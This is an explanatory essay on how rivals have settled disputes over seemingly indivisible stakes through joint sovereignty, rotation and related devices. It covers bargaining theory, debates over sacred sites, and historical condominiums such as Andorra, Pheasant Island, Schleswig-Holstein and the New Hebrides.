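# Historical Settlements of Seemingly Indivisible Disputes by Shared Sovereignty and Rotation

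## What makes a stake seem indivisible, and five ways to share one

Shared sovereignty and rotation are ways of settling a dispute over something that the rivals cannot, or will not, divide. Under shared sovereignty, two or more parties rule the same territory or institution together. Under rotation, they take turns holding all of it. Rulers, churches and governments have tried both, and several related arrangements, for cities, provinces, thrones, shrines and the office of prime minister. Some settlements lasted for centuries, while others collapsed within a few years.

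An indivisible stake is something in dispute that, according to at least one party, loses most of its worth when split. The term can mislead, because almost anything can be split. *Dividing the Indivisible*, by the economist H. Peyton Young (1994), makes this point and lists reasons people still call things indivisible: history and culture (Jerusalem), geometry (there is only one South Pole), symbolism (the name Macedonia), and aesthetics (the Mona Lisa). Young recounts that when officials divided the property of British India in 1947, Pakistan received the A to K volume of a dictionary and India received L to Z. The split was fairly even, but neither country got a usable dictionary.

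### Why such stakes might cause war

Suppose that two states, A and B, both claim a territory worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and each loses 10 in the war whoever wins. Fighting is therefore worth 40 to each state (half of 100, minus 10). Both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40, so A's share can lie anywhere between 40 and 60. Political scientists call this gap the bargaining range. Its width is 20, the combined wartime losses that the two states avoid by not fighting.

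The political scientist James Fearon put the argument in general form in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Suppose A would win a war against B with probability p, and the fighting would do A and B damage worth a and b, as fractions of the stake. Both sides then prefer any split that gives A between p − a and p + b to war. A lopsided balance of force shifts this range but doesn't eliminate it. If A would win eight times in ten and each side would lose a tenth of the stake's value by fighting, A's share has to fall between 70 and 90 percent. This leaves the question of why anyone fights when such deals exist.

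Fearon's two main answers have nothing to do with the nature of the stake. The first is hidden information, because each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each has a motive to bluff. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each values war at 60, and no split of 100 can satisfy both. The second is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and no court stands above them to enforce it. Suppose A and B are evenly matched today and agree to halve the territory, but both know that A's chance of winning will soon rise to 80%. War will then be worth 70 to A, and A will have no reason to accept 50. B can then expect 30 at most, but fighting now is worth 40. B may therefore attack at once, even though both sides would prefer a lasting equal split.

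Indivisibility is the remaining candidate and seems the simplest. If nobody can split the territory, one side gets all 100 and the other gets nothing. The side that gets nothing would do better to fight for an expected 40. The range from 40 to 60 still exists in theory, but no available outcome falls inside it. University courses teach the point this way, as in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Applications*.

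A stake does not have to be perfectly indivisible for this to happen. An even split may destroy some of the value, as with the dictionary. Each half is then better than war only if it is worth more than 40, so the split must destroy less than 20, the total loss from fighting. Whether a stake counts as indivisible therefore depends on how much value splitting it would destroy compared with war. If fighting took only 2 from each side, war would be worth 48 to each, and a split that destroyed as little as 5 would be too wasteful to accept.

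Fearon doubted that many real disputes fit this description. A could keep the whole territory and pay B 50 in money or in concessions on another issue. Failing that, the rivals could draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done with construction contracts, or they could alternate. Fearon's example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. The candidates could in principle have taken turns reigning, but such an odd monarchy would have been "domestically unworkable", so the obstacle was politics and convention rather than the throne itself.

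Scholars disagree about how far this reasoning goes. Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that even a truly unsplittable stake leaves deals that both sides prefer to war. Ron Hassner holds that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and Stacie Goddard, in *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy* (2009), that rivals make territory indivisible by the way they argue for their claims. Young explains the link with conflict in terms of fairness. Things that are hard to distribute are hard to distribute justly, and people who feel cheated may fight over them. The arithmetic above leaves out this sense of unfairness. In the example, a share of 41 is better than war, but a government that believes it is entitled to half may well reject it.

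### Sovereignty, possession and use

Young's remedy is to divide such a thing "notionally rather than physically", by creating separate rights to it. This is possible because owning a territory normally combines sovereignty, possession and use rights, which need not all belong to one state. Sovereignty is final legal authority over a place, recognised by other states. Possession is control on the ground, such as policing the streets, collecting the taxes or keeping the keys. Use rights are narrower, and cover entering, fishing, mining, worshipping or settling.

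The 1903 lease of Guantánamo Bay, for example, separates sovereignty from control. In the text published by the U.S. State Department, Cuba keeps "ultimate sovereignty" over the area, while the United States exercises "complete jurisdiction and control" for as long as it occupies the base. Ships engaged in Cuban trade may pass freely through the leased waters.

Peru and Ecuador settled a dispute by separating ownership of land from sovereignty over it. In 1995 their armies fought in the jungle around an outpost called Tiwinza, which became a point of honour in Ecuador. Under the settlement of 1998, Peru kept sovereignty over the site and gave Ecuador one square kilometre of it, free of charge, as private property. Ecuador has much the same rights as any landowner under Peruvian law, except that it may not transfer the land and Peru may not seize it.

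Separating the rights can also increase the number of parties that must consent to a deal. In May 2025 Britain and Mauritius agreed that Mauritius would become sovereign over the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean, while Britain would have extensive rights over its largest island, Diego Garcia, for 99 years so that an American military base there could keep operating. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026), the treaty had stalled by October 2026. The British Parliament had failed to pass the necessary legislation, the United States had withdrawn its earlier support, and Britain's defence secretary had conceded that the treaty could not go ahead without American backing. The American objection was enough to stop the transfer, even though the United States claims no sovereignty over the islands.

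### Five devices

Young counts eight ways to allocate an indivisible thing. Tossing a coin, compensating the loser, and giving the thing to whoever has the best claim all end with one owner. Selling it ends with an outside owner and cash to divide. The five ways that avoid a sole winner among the rivals are the ones that matter for shared sovereignty and rotation.

- Joint rule: the rivals govern the whole together. After the Second World War, Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union ran the centre of Vienna through a single council.
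- Turns: each rival holds the whole for a set period. An American court once settled a family quarrel over a rocking chair in this way.
- Separating ownership from use: one party keeps the title and another gets the practical benefit, as at Guantánamo.
- Custody by a third party: an outsider holds the stake so that no rival does. In 1947 the United Nations General Assembly proposed that the UN itself administer Jerusalem, though the plan never took effect.
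- Leaving the stake unowned: everyone agrees that nobody may claim it. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 no state can acquire sovereignty over the Moon.

Lawyers call joint rule by states a condominium, which Joel Samuels (2008) defines in *Condominium Arrangements in International Practice* as joint sovereignty by two or more states over one territory. Settlements often combine devices. In Vienna, for example, the four powers ruled jointly through a council and took turns chairing it.

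The devices differ in how much the rivals must cooperate. Joint rulers must keep agreeing about policing, taxes and drains, perhaps for decades, whereas rivals who take turns need to cooperate only on the day of the handover, when a great deal is at risk. Custody requires neither kind of cooperation, but it does require an outsider whom both will accept. Young gives a small example from the division of India. The viceroy's aide, Peter Howes, tossed a coin for two sets of ceremonial carriages, and India won the gold ones. That left a single coachman's posthorn. The Pakistani representative was already fuming, and a second lost toss might have been too much for him, so Howes announced that neither country would have the horn and took it himself.

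### How turns can imitate a split

Taking turns comes close to the 50–50 division that an indivisible stake seems to rule out. In *Taking Turns*, the legal scholar Dan Kelly contrasts the rocking chair with the baseball Barry Bonds hit for his record-setting 73rd home run of the season. Two men claimed the ball, and the court ordered them to sell it and divide the proceeds. The chair's owners instead divided its use over time, and it stayed whole and in the family.

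When two sides take turns holding a stake, a later turn is worth less because people prefer to have things sooner and the future is uncertain. Economists measure this with a discount factor. If this factor is 0.9, a turn next period is worth 90% as much as a turn now. If A goes first, A's turn counts as 1 and B's as 0.9, for a total of 1.9. A's share is then 1/1.9, or about 53 of 100, and B's is 0.9/1.9, or about 47. The proportions stay the same if the turns go on forever, because both turns in each later pair shrink by the same factor. Both shares lie between 40 and 60, so both sides do better than by fighting, without dividing the stake.

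Longer turns reduce B's share. If the discount factor of 0.9 applies to each year of delay, B's share drops to 42 with three-year turns. With four-year turns it falls just below 40, so B would rather fight, and with ten-year turns it is only about 26. Shorter turns are fairer but require more handovers. Rivals of unequal strength can use unequal turns. Rivals can also toss a coin for the first turn, which gives each an expected 50 whatever the discount factor.

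All of this assumes that A hands the thing over. If B believes there is only an even chance of that, B's 47 is worth about 24, far less than war. Every rotation carries this danger, because the current holder has an incentive to refuse the handover. It also assumes that A returns the thing in the condition A found it. A rocking chair survives six months in a sister's living room, but a government with a year's control of a province could move settlers in or rewrite the land register before handing it over. Kelly notes that turns cost courts more to administer and monitor than a one-off remedy does, and states usually have no court to do the monitoring.

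Some laboratory evidence suggests that people can work out turns without a judge, though they lose some income in doing so. In *Concord and contention in a dynamic unstructured bargaining experiment with costly conflict*, Xue, Sitzia and Turocy (2023) had players bargain in real time over assets that paid a steady income, and charged them in proportion to how far their claims clashed. Most pairs lost a little to conflict, partly while negotiating who would have what when. The players could not use one turn to prevent the next, as a dynasty or government might, so the experiment helps show whether rivals can agree on a rotation but provides very little evidence about whether they will honour it.

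### Which settlements count as having held

Three tests help in judging the historical cases. The first is how long the settlement lasted, allowing for what the parties intended, so a stopgap that served its purpose for five years is not a failure. This test should check whether the central bargain is still in force, because a treaty can survive in name after its bargain has lapsed. Cooley and Spruyt (2009) show in *Contracting States* that governments often leave such agreements deliberately vague and open to renegotiation.

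A settlement is harder to sustain when the balance of power changes. An equal division between equals needs little explanation, since neither could expect to do better by force. If A then grows strong enough to win eight wars in ten, a half share falls well below the new range of 70 to 90. If the equal division still survives, something other than the balance of force must be supporting it, such as a guarantor, a habit, or a belief that the arrangement is right. A revolution or a new dynasty tests a settlement in a similar way, because the new rulers never agreed to it.

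The last test is the absence of violence over the stake. A settlement can pass despite lawsuits, insults and boycotts, but it fails if people are killed. None of the three tests measures consent. The Guantánamo lease has lasted since 1903, survived the Cuban revolution of 1959 and has not led to a war, yet Cuban governments since the revolution have called the American presence illegal and wanted it to end.

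The well-known cases are also not a random sample of disputes over indivisible things, and their selection biases the record in more than one direction. Long-lived arrangements are easier to notice than those that collapsed quickly, which makes sharing look more successful than it is. But Samuels observes that states have often turned to condominium as a last resort, after negotiations had failed, and have generally meant it to be temporary, so a poor record may reflect the disputes rather than condominium itself. The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, whom Samuels cites, suspected the opposite bias, that joint rule might work only between states already on good terms, which could have found a simpler arrangement. Rivals who settled quietly with a payment may never appear in the literature on indivisible disputes, because their stake turned out to be divisible.

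For these reasons, counting successes and failures among famous cases does not give a success rate or the odds for the next dispute. Single cases are still useful. One shrine that hostile communities have shared for centuries is enough to refute the claim that such sharing is impossible, and studying how a settlement broke down can show which part failed.

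## Can a stake be impossible to share? Three opposing views

Hassner, Powell and Goddard disagree about why some stakes are hard to share, and each explanation calls for a different response from peacemakers. If Hassner is right that the obstacle is what a place means to believers, peacemakers need the clergy's help. If Powell is right that the obstacle is getting the parties to keep a deal, peacemakers need a way to enforce it. If Goddard is right that the obstacle is how leaders argue for their claims, peacemakers need to watch what leaders promise their followers.

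### Places that resist division

In Hassner's theory, whether a thing is indivisible depends on how people perceive it, not on whether it can be physically divided. *Sacred Space Conflicts* (Kono 2017) lists three conditions that must all hold. Splitting the thing must reduce its value to those who want it. Its boundaries must be clear enough that the rivals are claiming the same thing. Nothing else can replace it, which Hassner calls "nonfungible". An indivisible thing causes a dispute only when more than one party insists on owning it.

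Most valuable assets fail at least one of these conditions. Dumper observes in *Managing Contested Holy Sites* that rivals can exchange, divide or pay compensation for mineral deposits, farmland and factories, but cannot do the same with a mosque or a cemetery.

Hassner's *What Is Sacred Space?*, a chapter of *War on Sacred Grounds* (2009), draws on Mircea Eliade, a scholar of religion, to explain why holy places meet all three conditions. According to Eliade, believers go to a sacred place to communicate with the divine, be near a divine presence, and see the order of the universe reflected in the site's design. Many believers regard such a place as the centre of the world. For example, the ancient Greeks kept a carved "navel" stone in the temple at Delphi, where they believed two ravens sent by Zeus from opposite ends of the earth had met.

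A centre of this kind has no substitute. In one Muslim tradition attributed to Muhammad, a single prayer counts as a thousand in Jerusalem, ten thousand in Medina and a hundred thousand in Mecca. A centre also cannot lose a part and keep its meaning. According to Naama's review of *War on Sacred Grounds*, Hassner holds that believers see an attempt to divide such a site as sacrilege.

Sacred sites need clear boundaries because believers fear desecration. Wrong dress or conduct may offend the divine presence, so the community has to mark where its rules begin, control who enters and supervise what they do inside. Hassner compares this to a state's control of its territory. This need for control is also the best reason for thinking that two religions cannot share a shrine. If one community's rules forbid what the other's require, they cannot both decide what happens there, even if each is willing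 to let the other in.

Hassner expects conflict to be most likely at sacred sites that are both important to the faith and strictly controlled, with tight limits on entry and behaviour. Mount Kailash in Tibet is holy to four religions, but hardly anyone reaches the peak, so there is little to fight about. St Peter's Basilica in Rome is central to Catholicism but admits tourists of all faiths with few restrictions. Because these features are visible in advance, Hassner claims an advantage over scholars who trace indivisibility to politics. He argues that if rivals could easily create and dissolve indivisibility, nobody could predict which places would cause trouble, and such disputes should be easier to end than they are.

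Hayden (2018), in *Competitive Sharing of Supposedly Indivisible Sacred Spaces*, accuses Hassner of ignoring the many places and periods in which people have shared shrines. In passages that Kono quotes, Hassner accepts that a powerful third party can force rivals to divide a shrine, but he expects the result to be violent and short-lived, with each side waiting for the balance of power to change. He also counts separate hours and physical barriers among the failed solutions, which can be tested against the records of Hebron, Jerusalem and Ayodhya. His prediction needs a time limit, because no evidence could refute the theory if an arrangement that has lasted for centuries still counts as one that is about to fail.

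The 2025 edition of Hassner's *War on Sacred Grounds* reassesses his findings and adds a survey of continuing conflicts. Its summary repeats the central claim that holy places "cannot be shared or divided as other territories would".

According to the same summary, purely political means cannot resolve these disputes, which leaves room for religious ones. Hassner argues that clergy can sometimes change what a holy place requires. His main example is from 1979, when rebels seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca. Islamic law forbids fighting there, but Saudi Arabia's senior religious scholars found a legal basis for using firearms, and the government put down the revolt. But that ruling helped a government recover a shrine from rebels of its own faith, which clergy can support much more easily than sharing it with another religion. Dumper describes a senior cleric in Jerusalem who despaired of reaching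 agreement with his counterparts and concluded that the clergy's involvement was itself an obstacle.

Kono would go further and exclude religious claims from the negotiations. He argues that the public suffers the violence whatever its beliefs, so the parties should rely on reasons that people of any faith could accept. This would be fairer to outsiders, but the settlement would still need the cooperation of believers whose reasons the negotiators had refused to consider.

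### The doctrine that sovereignty is single

Lawyers and political theorists have also claimed that sovereignty cannot be shared. Hans Morgenthau, a theorist of international politics, wrote that "sovereignty over the same territory cannot reside simultaneously in two different authorities". Bartelson (2011) explains the reasoning in *On the Indivisibility of Sovereignty*. On this view, sovereignty differs from other kinds of power because it is single, and dividing it within a state would break the state into parts.

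The doctrine identifies a practical problem. Suppose two governments share a province and disagree about whether to hang a murderer. If a rule determines which government prevails, that government seems to be the real sovereign. If no rule does, the province has no final authority on the matter, and the case stays undecided.

The jurist Lauterpacht rejected the doctrine. In a passage that Samuels quotes, he found nothing in legal theory or the nature of sovereignty to prevent its permanent division by agreement. The two governments could agree in advance that neither may hang anyone without the other's consent, and they would then hold final authority jointly. This answers the logical objection, but each government would still have a veto, which it could use if it gained from delay.

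Belief that sovereignty is indivisible can also lead governments to reject sharing it before anyone tries. When Russia sought joint sovereignty over disputed waters in the Barents Sea, Norway resisted any wording that implied it. Samuels blames the failure of many condominiums in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries largely on governments that defined themselves by indivisible sovereignty. He thinks the prospects for condominiums have improved because members of the European Union have since handed substantial powers to common institutions.

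It is harder to dismiss Lauterpacht's practical objection that states friendly enough to run a condominium could find a simpler solution. If hostile states cannot run one either, joint rule is never useful. But domestic politics can prevent even friendly governments from giving up a claim, so a simpler solution such as a border or a sale may be impossible. Samuels adds that giving the whole territory to one side also has a drawback, because the loser often keeps its claim and waits for a chance to retake the territory.

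### A deal that nobody can enforce

Powell starts by granting that the stake cannot be split. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning a war for a territory worth 100, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. War is then worth 56 to A (70% of 80) and 24 to B (30% of 80).

Now suppose they draw lots for the undivided territory instead, with 70 tickets for A and 30 for B. The draw is worth 70 to A and 30 to B. Both do better than they would by fighting, and their combined gain of 20 equals the value the war would have destroyed.

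Powell shows that both sides would prefer a lottery to any damaging way of settling who gets an indivisible thing, as long as the lottery keeps each side's chance of winning the same. The lottery removes the damage they expect and changes nothing else. This is true even of leaders who enjoy risk, because the gamble is the same. A rotation could have much the same effect if A held the territory for seven months in every ten.

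The loser of the draw still has an army and can attack. If A wins, B has nothing, and war is still worth 24 to B, so B attacks. If B wins, A has an even stronger reason to attack, since war is worth 56 to A. Both can foresee this, so neither has much reason to trust the lottery. War avoids this problem in Powell's model because it eliminates the loser. Powell compares the lottery with arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a lawsuit but is of little use if the loser can ignore the ruling and go to court anyway.

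Powell concludes that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. He is left with two causes, hidden information and the commitment problem, and treats an indivisible stake as a case of the second. To show that hidden information cannot explain everything, he cites Fearon's work on civil wars. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and resolve, so hidden information doesn't explain well why they keep fighting. These figures don't show that the commitment problem is the explanation, though, because fighters who believed that their homeland was indivisible might also continue for a decade.

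A side that expects its rival to grow stronger may attack at once, and Powell works out how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose the territory yields a steady income, A and B are evenly matched, and war would permanently destroy a fifth of the income. B can then expect 40% of the original income by fighting now. If A's chance of winning will rise to 70%, A will demand 56%, leaving B with 44%, so B is better off waiting. If it will rise to 80%, A will demand 64%, leaving B with 36%, so B fights now if it cares enough about the future. In this example, A's chance of winning must rise by more than 25 percentage points to give B a reason to attack.

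The settlement itself may cause the power shift. Powell's examples include the Golan Heights, high ground that affects who would win the next war. Sharing or rotating such a place is more dangerous than sharing one with only symbolic value, because each turn could strengthen the holder's position before the next handover.

Powell's argument that a lottery beats war assumes that the parties care only about who ends up with the stake and how much damage they suffer. This is especially doubtful for sacred stakes. A community may consider it a duty to fight for a shrine and a sin to raffle it, even if the odds are identical. For that community the lottery is worse than war, and better enforcement would not change this. The argument also requires the parties to agree on the odds. If A thinks it would win a war seven times in ten and B thinks the chances are even, they will disagree about how many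 tickets each should get.

### Indivisibility made by politics

Goddard (2010) criticizes both explanations. Bargaining theorists reduce indivisibility to another negotiating problem, and so miss that it can be socially real even when it is not a physical fact. Scholars who trace it to ethnic or religious attachment make the opposite mistake. Leaders can use the same identity for different purposes, so it cannot by itself determine whether they will divide a territory.

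Goddard attributes indivisibility to the way each side justifies its claim. For example, a prime minister may want a disputed province and need support at home. If she argues that the country needs the province's mines, she can later accept half of them. But if she argues that the nation cannot exist without the province and that its present rulers are thieves, accepting half would mean admitting that thieves have a right to the other half, and the supporters she attracted with that argument would desert her. Her rival has to answer the accusation and may make an equally absolute claim. Both leaders are then locked into negotiating as if the province were indivisible, even if neither believed it was at the start.

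Goddard writes that the disputes over Jerusalem, Kosovo, Kashmir and Ulster have been so hard to resolve that their indivisibility has come to look natural. Hassner, who emphasizes belief much more, has also found that territory comes to seem indivisible as a dispute continues. If so, negotiators have more room to compromise early in a dispute, before leaders have spent years arguing that compromise is unthinkable.

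Monica Toft, another political scientist, doubts that it matters where indivisibility comes from. The baby in the story of King Solomon is indivisible by nature and a homeland is indivisible because people have made it so, but a negotiator faces the same problem in both cases unless people can easily undo what they have made. The anthropologist Richard Sosis responds in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*. He agrees that beliefs about indivisibility are hard to change and that shrines and sacred objects are generally indivisible, but argues that sacred land, meaning a whole city, region or country, is not.

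Ritual creates a shrine, walls mark its edges, and improper behaviour can defile it. Sacred land, by contrast, usually has vague borders, and people farm, trade and dump rubbish on it without making it less holy. Sosis thinks believers therefore have two ideas of sacred land, one of a physical place and one of an ideal place. Jews say "Next year in Jerusalem" and never "Next year in West Jerusalem", because they have the ideal city in mind. Politicians could divide the physical city while leaving the ideal one whole.

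Sosis saw how flexible the borders can be during fieldwork in northern Israel. People told him that the holy figures buried at Meron protected the town from terrorism. In August 2002 a suicide bomber killed nine bus passengers at the Meron junction. When Sosis went back and asked about the attack, the same people defended their belief by saying that the junction lay outside Meron's historical boundaries.

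Governments have made similar adjustments. Successive Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, but Israel dismantled its settlements there in 2005. A state can therefore give up land it has called eternal, although giving up land is different from sharing it. Sosis relies mainly on the Jewish relationship to Israel and says that other cases need study. Saudi Arabia bars non-Muslims from the whole of Mecca and Medina, which fits poorly with his claim that sacred land rarely excludes outsiders. His argument also offers more hope for settling disputes over cities and provinces than over the shrines inside them.

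Experiments on what psychologists call sacred values, which people refuse to trade for material goods, help explain which offers might work. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent conflict*, a 2007 paper by Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues, reports experiments with Israelis and Palestinians. Offers of money in return for compromise hardened opposition. Symbolic concessions helped, and Sosis notes that gestures of little economic value, such as apologies, mattered considerably.

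These results count against Fearon's suggestion that one side could keep the whole stake and pay the other for its share. In a bargaining model, a payment can only make a deal more attractive, but in these experiments it insulted the people it was meant to persuade. The results support Hassner's view that money cannot replace something sacred, but they also suggest that opposition to compromise is less fixed than "indivisible" implies. The participants were reacting to proposed deals, so the experiments are better evidence of how the public would receive an offer than of whether a government would sign or honor it.

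### Where the views part

The historical cases bear on five points of dispute.

- Whether two parties can hold a place at once. Morgenthau's doctrine rules this out for sovereignty, and Hassner doubts that it can last at a shrine unless religious leaders support it. For Powell it can work as long as neither party would gain by seizing the whole.
- Whether the first holder hands over. Powell's reasoning suggests that the risk is greatest when a turn in possession also makes the holder stronger. Goddard's suggests looking at what the holder has told its followers about the rival's right to a turn.
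- Whether a third party, or nobody, can hold the stake. Either arrangement keeps it out of the rivals' hands, which eases Powell's problem. It may not satisfy believers who need to enforce their own rules at a shrine, and an outsider who admits everyone may, in their eyes, be the one desecrating it.
- Whether guarantors can replace trust. An outside power that punishes cheating would do for states what a court does for arbitration. Hassner's warning about forced divisions applies here, because the rivals may simply wait for the guarantor to weaken or lose interest.
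- Whether separation is better than sharing. A border spares the rivals from having to cooperate every day, and Sosis thinks that people can accept one across sacred land if their ideal of it stays whole. Samuels replies that the losing side may spend the next generation trying to move the border. Where both sides want the same building, a border has to leave it on one side or run through it.

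## Can two sovereigns rule one territory? Condominiums that lasted and condominiums that collapsed

Andorra, a state of about 90,000 people in the Pyrenees, has two heads of state, the Catholic bishop of Urgell in Spain and the president of France. They serve as co-princes under a settlement that a bishop and a count first made in 1278. Most other attempts at joint rule have been far shorter, and the one in Schleswig-Holstein ended in war after two years.

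### Andorra's two lords

The bishops of Urgell acquired the lordship of Andorra's valleys in the twelfth century and granted it to a local noble family as their vassals. In 1208 the family's rights passed by marriage and inheritance to the counts of Foix, on the northern side of the Pyrenees. The bishop now had a vassal much stronger than himself, and later bishops and counts fought over who was really lord. In September 1278 arbitrators persuaded Bishop Pere d'Urtx and Count Roger-Bernard III to accept a *paréage*, a contract by which two lords held one lordship in common.

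The confidential brief *Co-Principality of Andorra* gives the main terms. Both lords had an equal title to the inhabitants' allegiance, and they took turns receiving the tribute. Each also appointed an official called a *veguer*, and the two officials administered justice together. Because the tribute alternated, neither lord had to trust the other's account of what the valleys had paid.

After the count started building a castle in Andorra, the two lords made a second agreement in 1288 that barred either from building a fortress there without the other's consent. This dealt with the danger Powell sees in sharing strategic ground, that one party can use its access to prepare to take the rest.

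The counts of Foix inherited the throne of Navarre in 1479. When Henry of Navarre became King Henry IV of France in 1589, he held the count's half of the title, so a Catalan bishop now shared Andorra with one of the strongest monarchs in Europe. In 1793 the French revolutionaries refused the tribute as a feudal relic and ended the connection. Napoleon restored the arrangement in 1806 at the Andorrans' request, and the French head of state has held the title ever since.

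According to Archontology's *Andorra*, the two lords became equals only in the twentieth century, and until 1967 their delegates issued laws in the name of "the Mitre" and "France" rather than of two co-princes. Little was at stake by then, as the Andorrans paid 960 francs to the French co-prince in one year and 460 pesetas to the bishop in the next, along with some hams, cheeses and poultry.

In 1993 Andorra adopted its first written constitution and joined the United Nations. The Consell General, Andorra's parliament, records that three delegations drafted the text, one from parliament and one from each co-prince, and that voters approved it on 14 March. The co-princes gave up the power to govern, but they still sign laws, grant pardons jointly, and each choose one of the four judges of the constitutional court. They also take part in negotiating some treaties with France and Spain, including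 those on security and territory.

The co-princes' duty to sign laws is now causing trouble over abortion, which Andorra bans completely. In October 2026 the government approved a bill to stop punishing women who have abortions but keep prison terms of up to three years for doctors who perform them. Gazeta do Povo's *Bispo católico enfrenta pressão para assinar lei que descriminaliza aborto* (2026) explains the constitutional rule for such cases. The co-princes have to sign a law within 8 to 15 days. If "circumstances" prevent one of them from signing, the law takes effect with the other's signature and a countersignature from the head of government or the president of parliament. In 2019 Bishop Joan-Enric Vives did not sign laws on assisted reproduction and children's rights, and both took effect anyway.

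Under the signature rule, the bishop can't block a law alone, but he can give the Church a say by threatening to resign. Pope Francis reportedly warned the Andorran government in 2018 that decriminalizing abortion would force the bishop to abdicate. A year later, Bishop Vives reportedly said he would step down if President Macron approved an abortion law in his place. The head of government, Xavier Espot, says in Altaveu's *Espot vol aprovar la llei per despenalitzar l’avortament “aquesta legislatura”* that Andorra is sovereign and may decide for itself, but must not cross the "red line" that would put the co-principality at risk.

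Espot and Ladislau Baró, the minister responsible for the bill, met the Vatican's secretary of state twice before the government approved it. Baró calls these meetings a dialogue, not a negotiation. The Andorran press expects the new bishop, Josep-Lluís Serrano Pentinat, to leave the law unsigned and stay in office, but the politicians are less sure. In Altaveu's *Concòrdia veu curta la llei de l'avortament*, one opposition party dismisses the bill as no advance, while another warns that it may have upset the Church enough to endanger the co-principality. By mid-November parliament had not scheduled a vote.

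### Is Andorra a condominium?

Scholars disagree about whether Andorra is a condominium. Perkins's *Edification from the Andorran Model* (2014) treats it as a surviving condominium and a reason for optimism about new ones. In one footnote, Samuels calls Andorra an "excellent example" of how condominiums on a frontier tend to be short-lived, although the arrangement dates from 1278. In another, he denies that it is strictly a condominium, because France took over the count's rights but Spain never acquired the bishop's, so a state shared Andorra with a person.

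In the early twentieth century, French courts disagreed about Andorra's status. One held that Andorrans were foreigners, while another held that the territory was not foreign because France had sovereign rights there.

The constitution weakens Perkins's case for the present day. In its preamble, reproduced in Constitute Project's *Andorra 1993* (1993), the Andorran people act "in the exercise of their own sovereignty", and the summary *The Constitution of Andorra* quotes the article that vests sovereignty in them. Two people who jointly hold the office of head of state are not two sovereigns. For the period before 1993, the objection is mainly about the bishop's status, and it matters less. He and the French ruler each had final authority in the valleys, neither could lawfully exclude the other, and no higher lord settled their differences. Whatever lawyers call the arrangement, its seven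 centuries count against the view that two authorities cannot hold supreme power over the same place.

### Pheasant Island

France and Spain share a much smaller territory, Pheasant Island, at the other end of the Pyrenees. It lies in the river Bidasoa, which forms the border near the Atlantic coast. In 1659 French and Spanish ministers met there, with neither side as the other's guest, and signed the Peace of the Pyrenees, which ended 24 years of war. The next year Philip IV of Spain came to the island to hand over his daughter as Louis XIV's bride.

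The island's legal arrangement came after that peace, though popular accounts often date the rotation from it. A boundary treaty of 1856 made the island the undivided property of both states, and a convention of 1901 had them take turns policing it. Spain polices it from February to July and France from August to January, while sovereignty stays joint all year.

The handovers have continued for more than a century, through a civil war in Spain and a German occupation of France. They are a very weak test of whether rivals will surrender power on time, because the island is uninhabited and smaller than a hectare. A government that refused to hand it over in August would keep a few trees and a monument to the peace, but would start a quarrel with its neighbour. Neither government could do much in its six months to make the next handover harder.

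### Schleswig-Holstein, 1864–1866

The duchies of Schleswig and Holstein, between Denmark and the German lands, had long been treated as indivisible. When a Danish king became their ruler in 1460, he promised that they would remain "forever undivided", a phrase German nationalists later made a slogan. Holstein was German-speaking and belonged to the German Confederation, a league of German states, while Schleswig was partly Danish-speaking and lay outside it. When Denmark tried to bind Schleswig more closely to itself in 1863, Austria and Prussia went to war in support of the German claim and won.

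The Danish king ceded his rights to Schleswig, Holstein and the smaller duchy of Lauenburg jointly to the Prussian king and the Austrian emperor in the Treaty of Vienna of October 1864. The treaty did not settle what the victors would do with the duchies. Prussia bordered them and wanted control, especially of the naval harbour at Kiel. Austria was hundreds of kilometres away, had little use for them, and preferred to set up a new German state there under a local claimant, the Duke of Augustenburg.

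After months of quarrelling, Austria and Prussia signed the Gastein Convention in August 1865. They kept joint sovereignty over both duchies, but Prussia would administer Schleswig and Austria would administer Holstein. Austria sold its share of Lauenburg to Prussia for 2.5 million Danish thalers. Prussia also obtained military roads across Holstein and command of the harbour at Kiel, which was in Austria's half.

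The deal was barely a condominium any longer by the usual definition. The encyclopedia article *Condominium (international law)*, for example, defines a condominium as a territory whose rulers exercise their rights jointly, without dividing it into national zones. Samuels thinks the remaining joint title limited what either power could do in its own zone. In practice, the division made each government suspicious of how the other was using its zone. Austria let the duke's supporters campaign in Holstein, which Prussia saw as an attack on its rights in the whole territory.

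On 1 June 1866 Austria asked the assembly of the German Confederation to decide the duchies' future. Prussia called the appeal a breach of the Gastein Convention and marched into Holstein within days. Austria's garrison withdrew without a fight, but the assembly voted to mobilize against Prussia, and a general war began, which Prussia won in seven weeks. In the Treaty of Prague that August, Austria transferred all its rights in the duchies to Prussia.

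Samuels writes that the condominium's design could work only between states that trusted each other. He also argues that the two governments' shared ideology as conservative monarchies helped them run it, and that such an affinity can be essential. The first claim fits the outcome better, since the two were at war ten months after Gastein.

The war had causes beyond the duchies. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, wanted to push Austria out of German politics and might well have found another occasion to fight. Schleswig-Holstein is therefore a poor test of joint rule between rulers who mainly want to manage a territory. It shows more clearly what happens when one partner is ready to fight over something larger. Lauenburg was the only piece the rivals settled with money, and they did not fight over it.

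### The New Hebrides, 1906–1980

The New Hebrides, a South Pacific island chain that is now Vanuatu, had British and French settlers, traders and missionaries by the late nineteenth century. A joint naval commission protected them from 1887, but it left the islands open to other powers. In 1906 Britain and France agreed on a condominium. In instructions to officials the next year, they said the aim was partly to guard against "the possible appearance of a third Power".

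The two governments shared some things and duplicated others, an arrangement residents called the Pandemonium. Each had a resident commissioner, and the two commissioners had to agree on every major decision. Both states contributed equally to a common fund that paid for joint services such as public works. Both currencies and both languages were official. Each power also kept its own police force, under its own commandant, for its own nationals. Settlers from other countries had to choose which of the two legal systems would apply to them.

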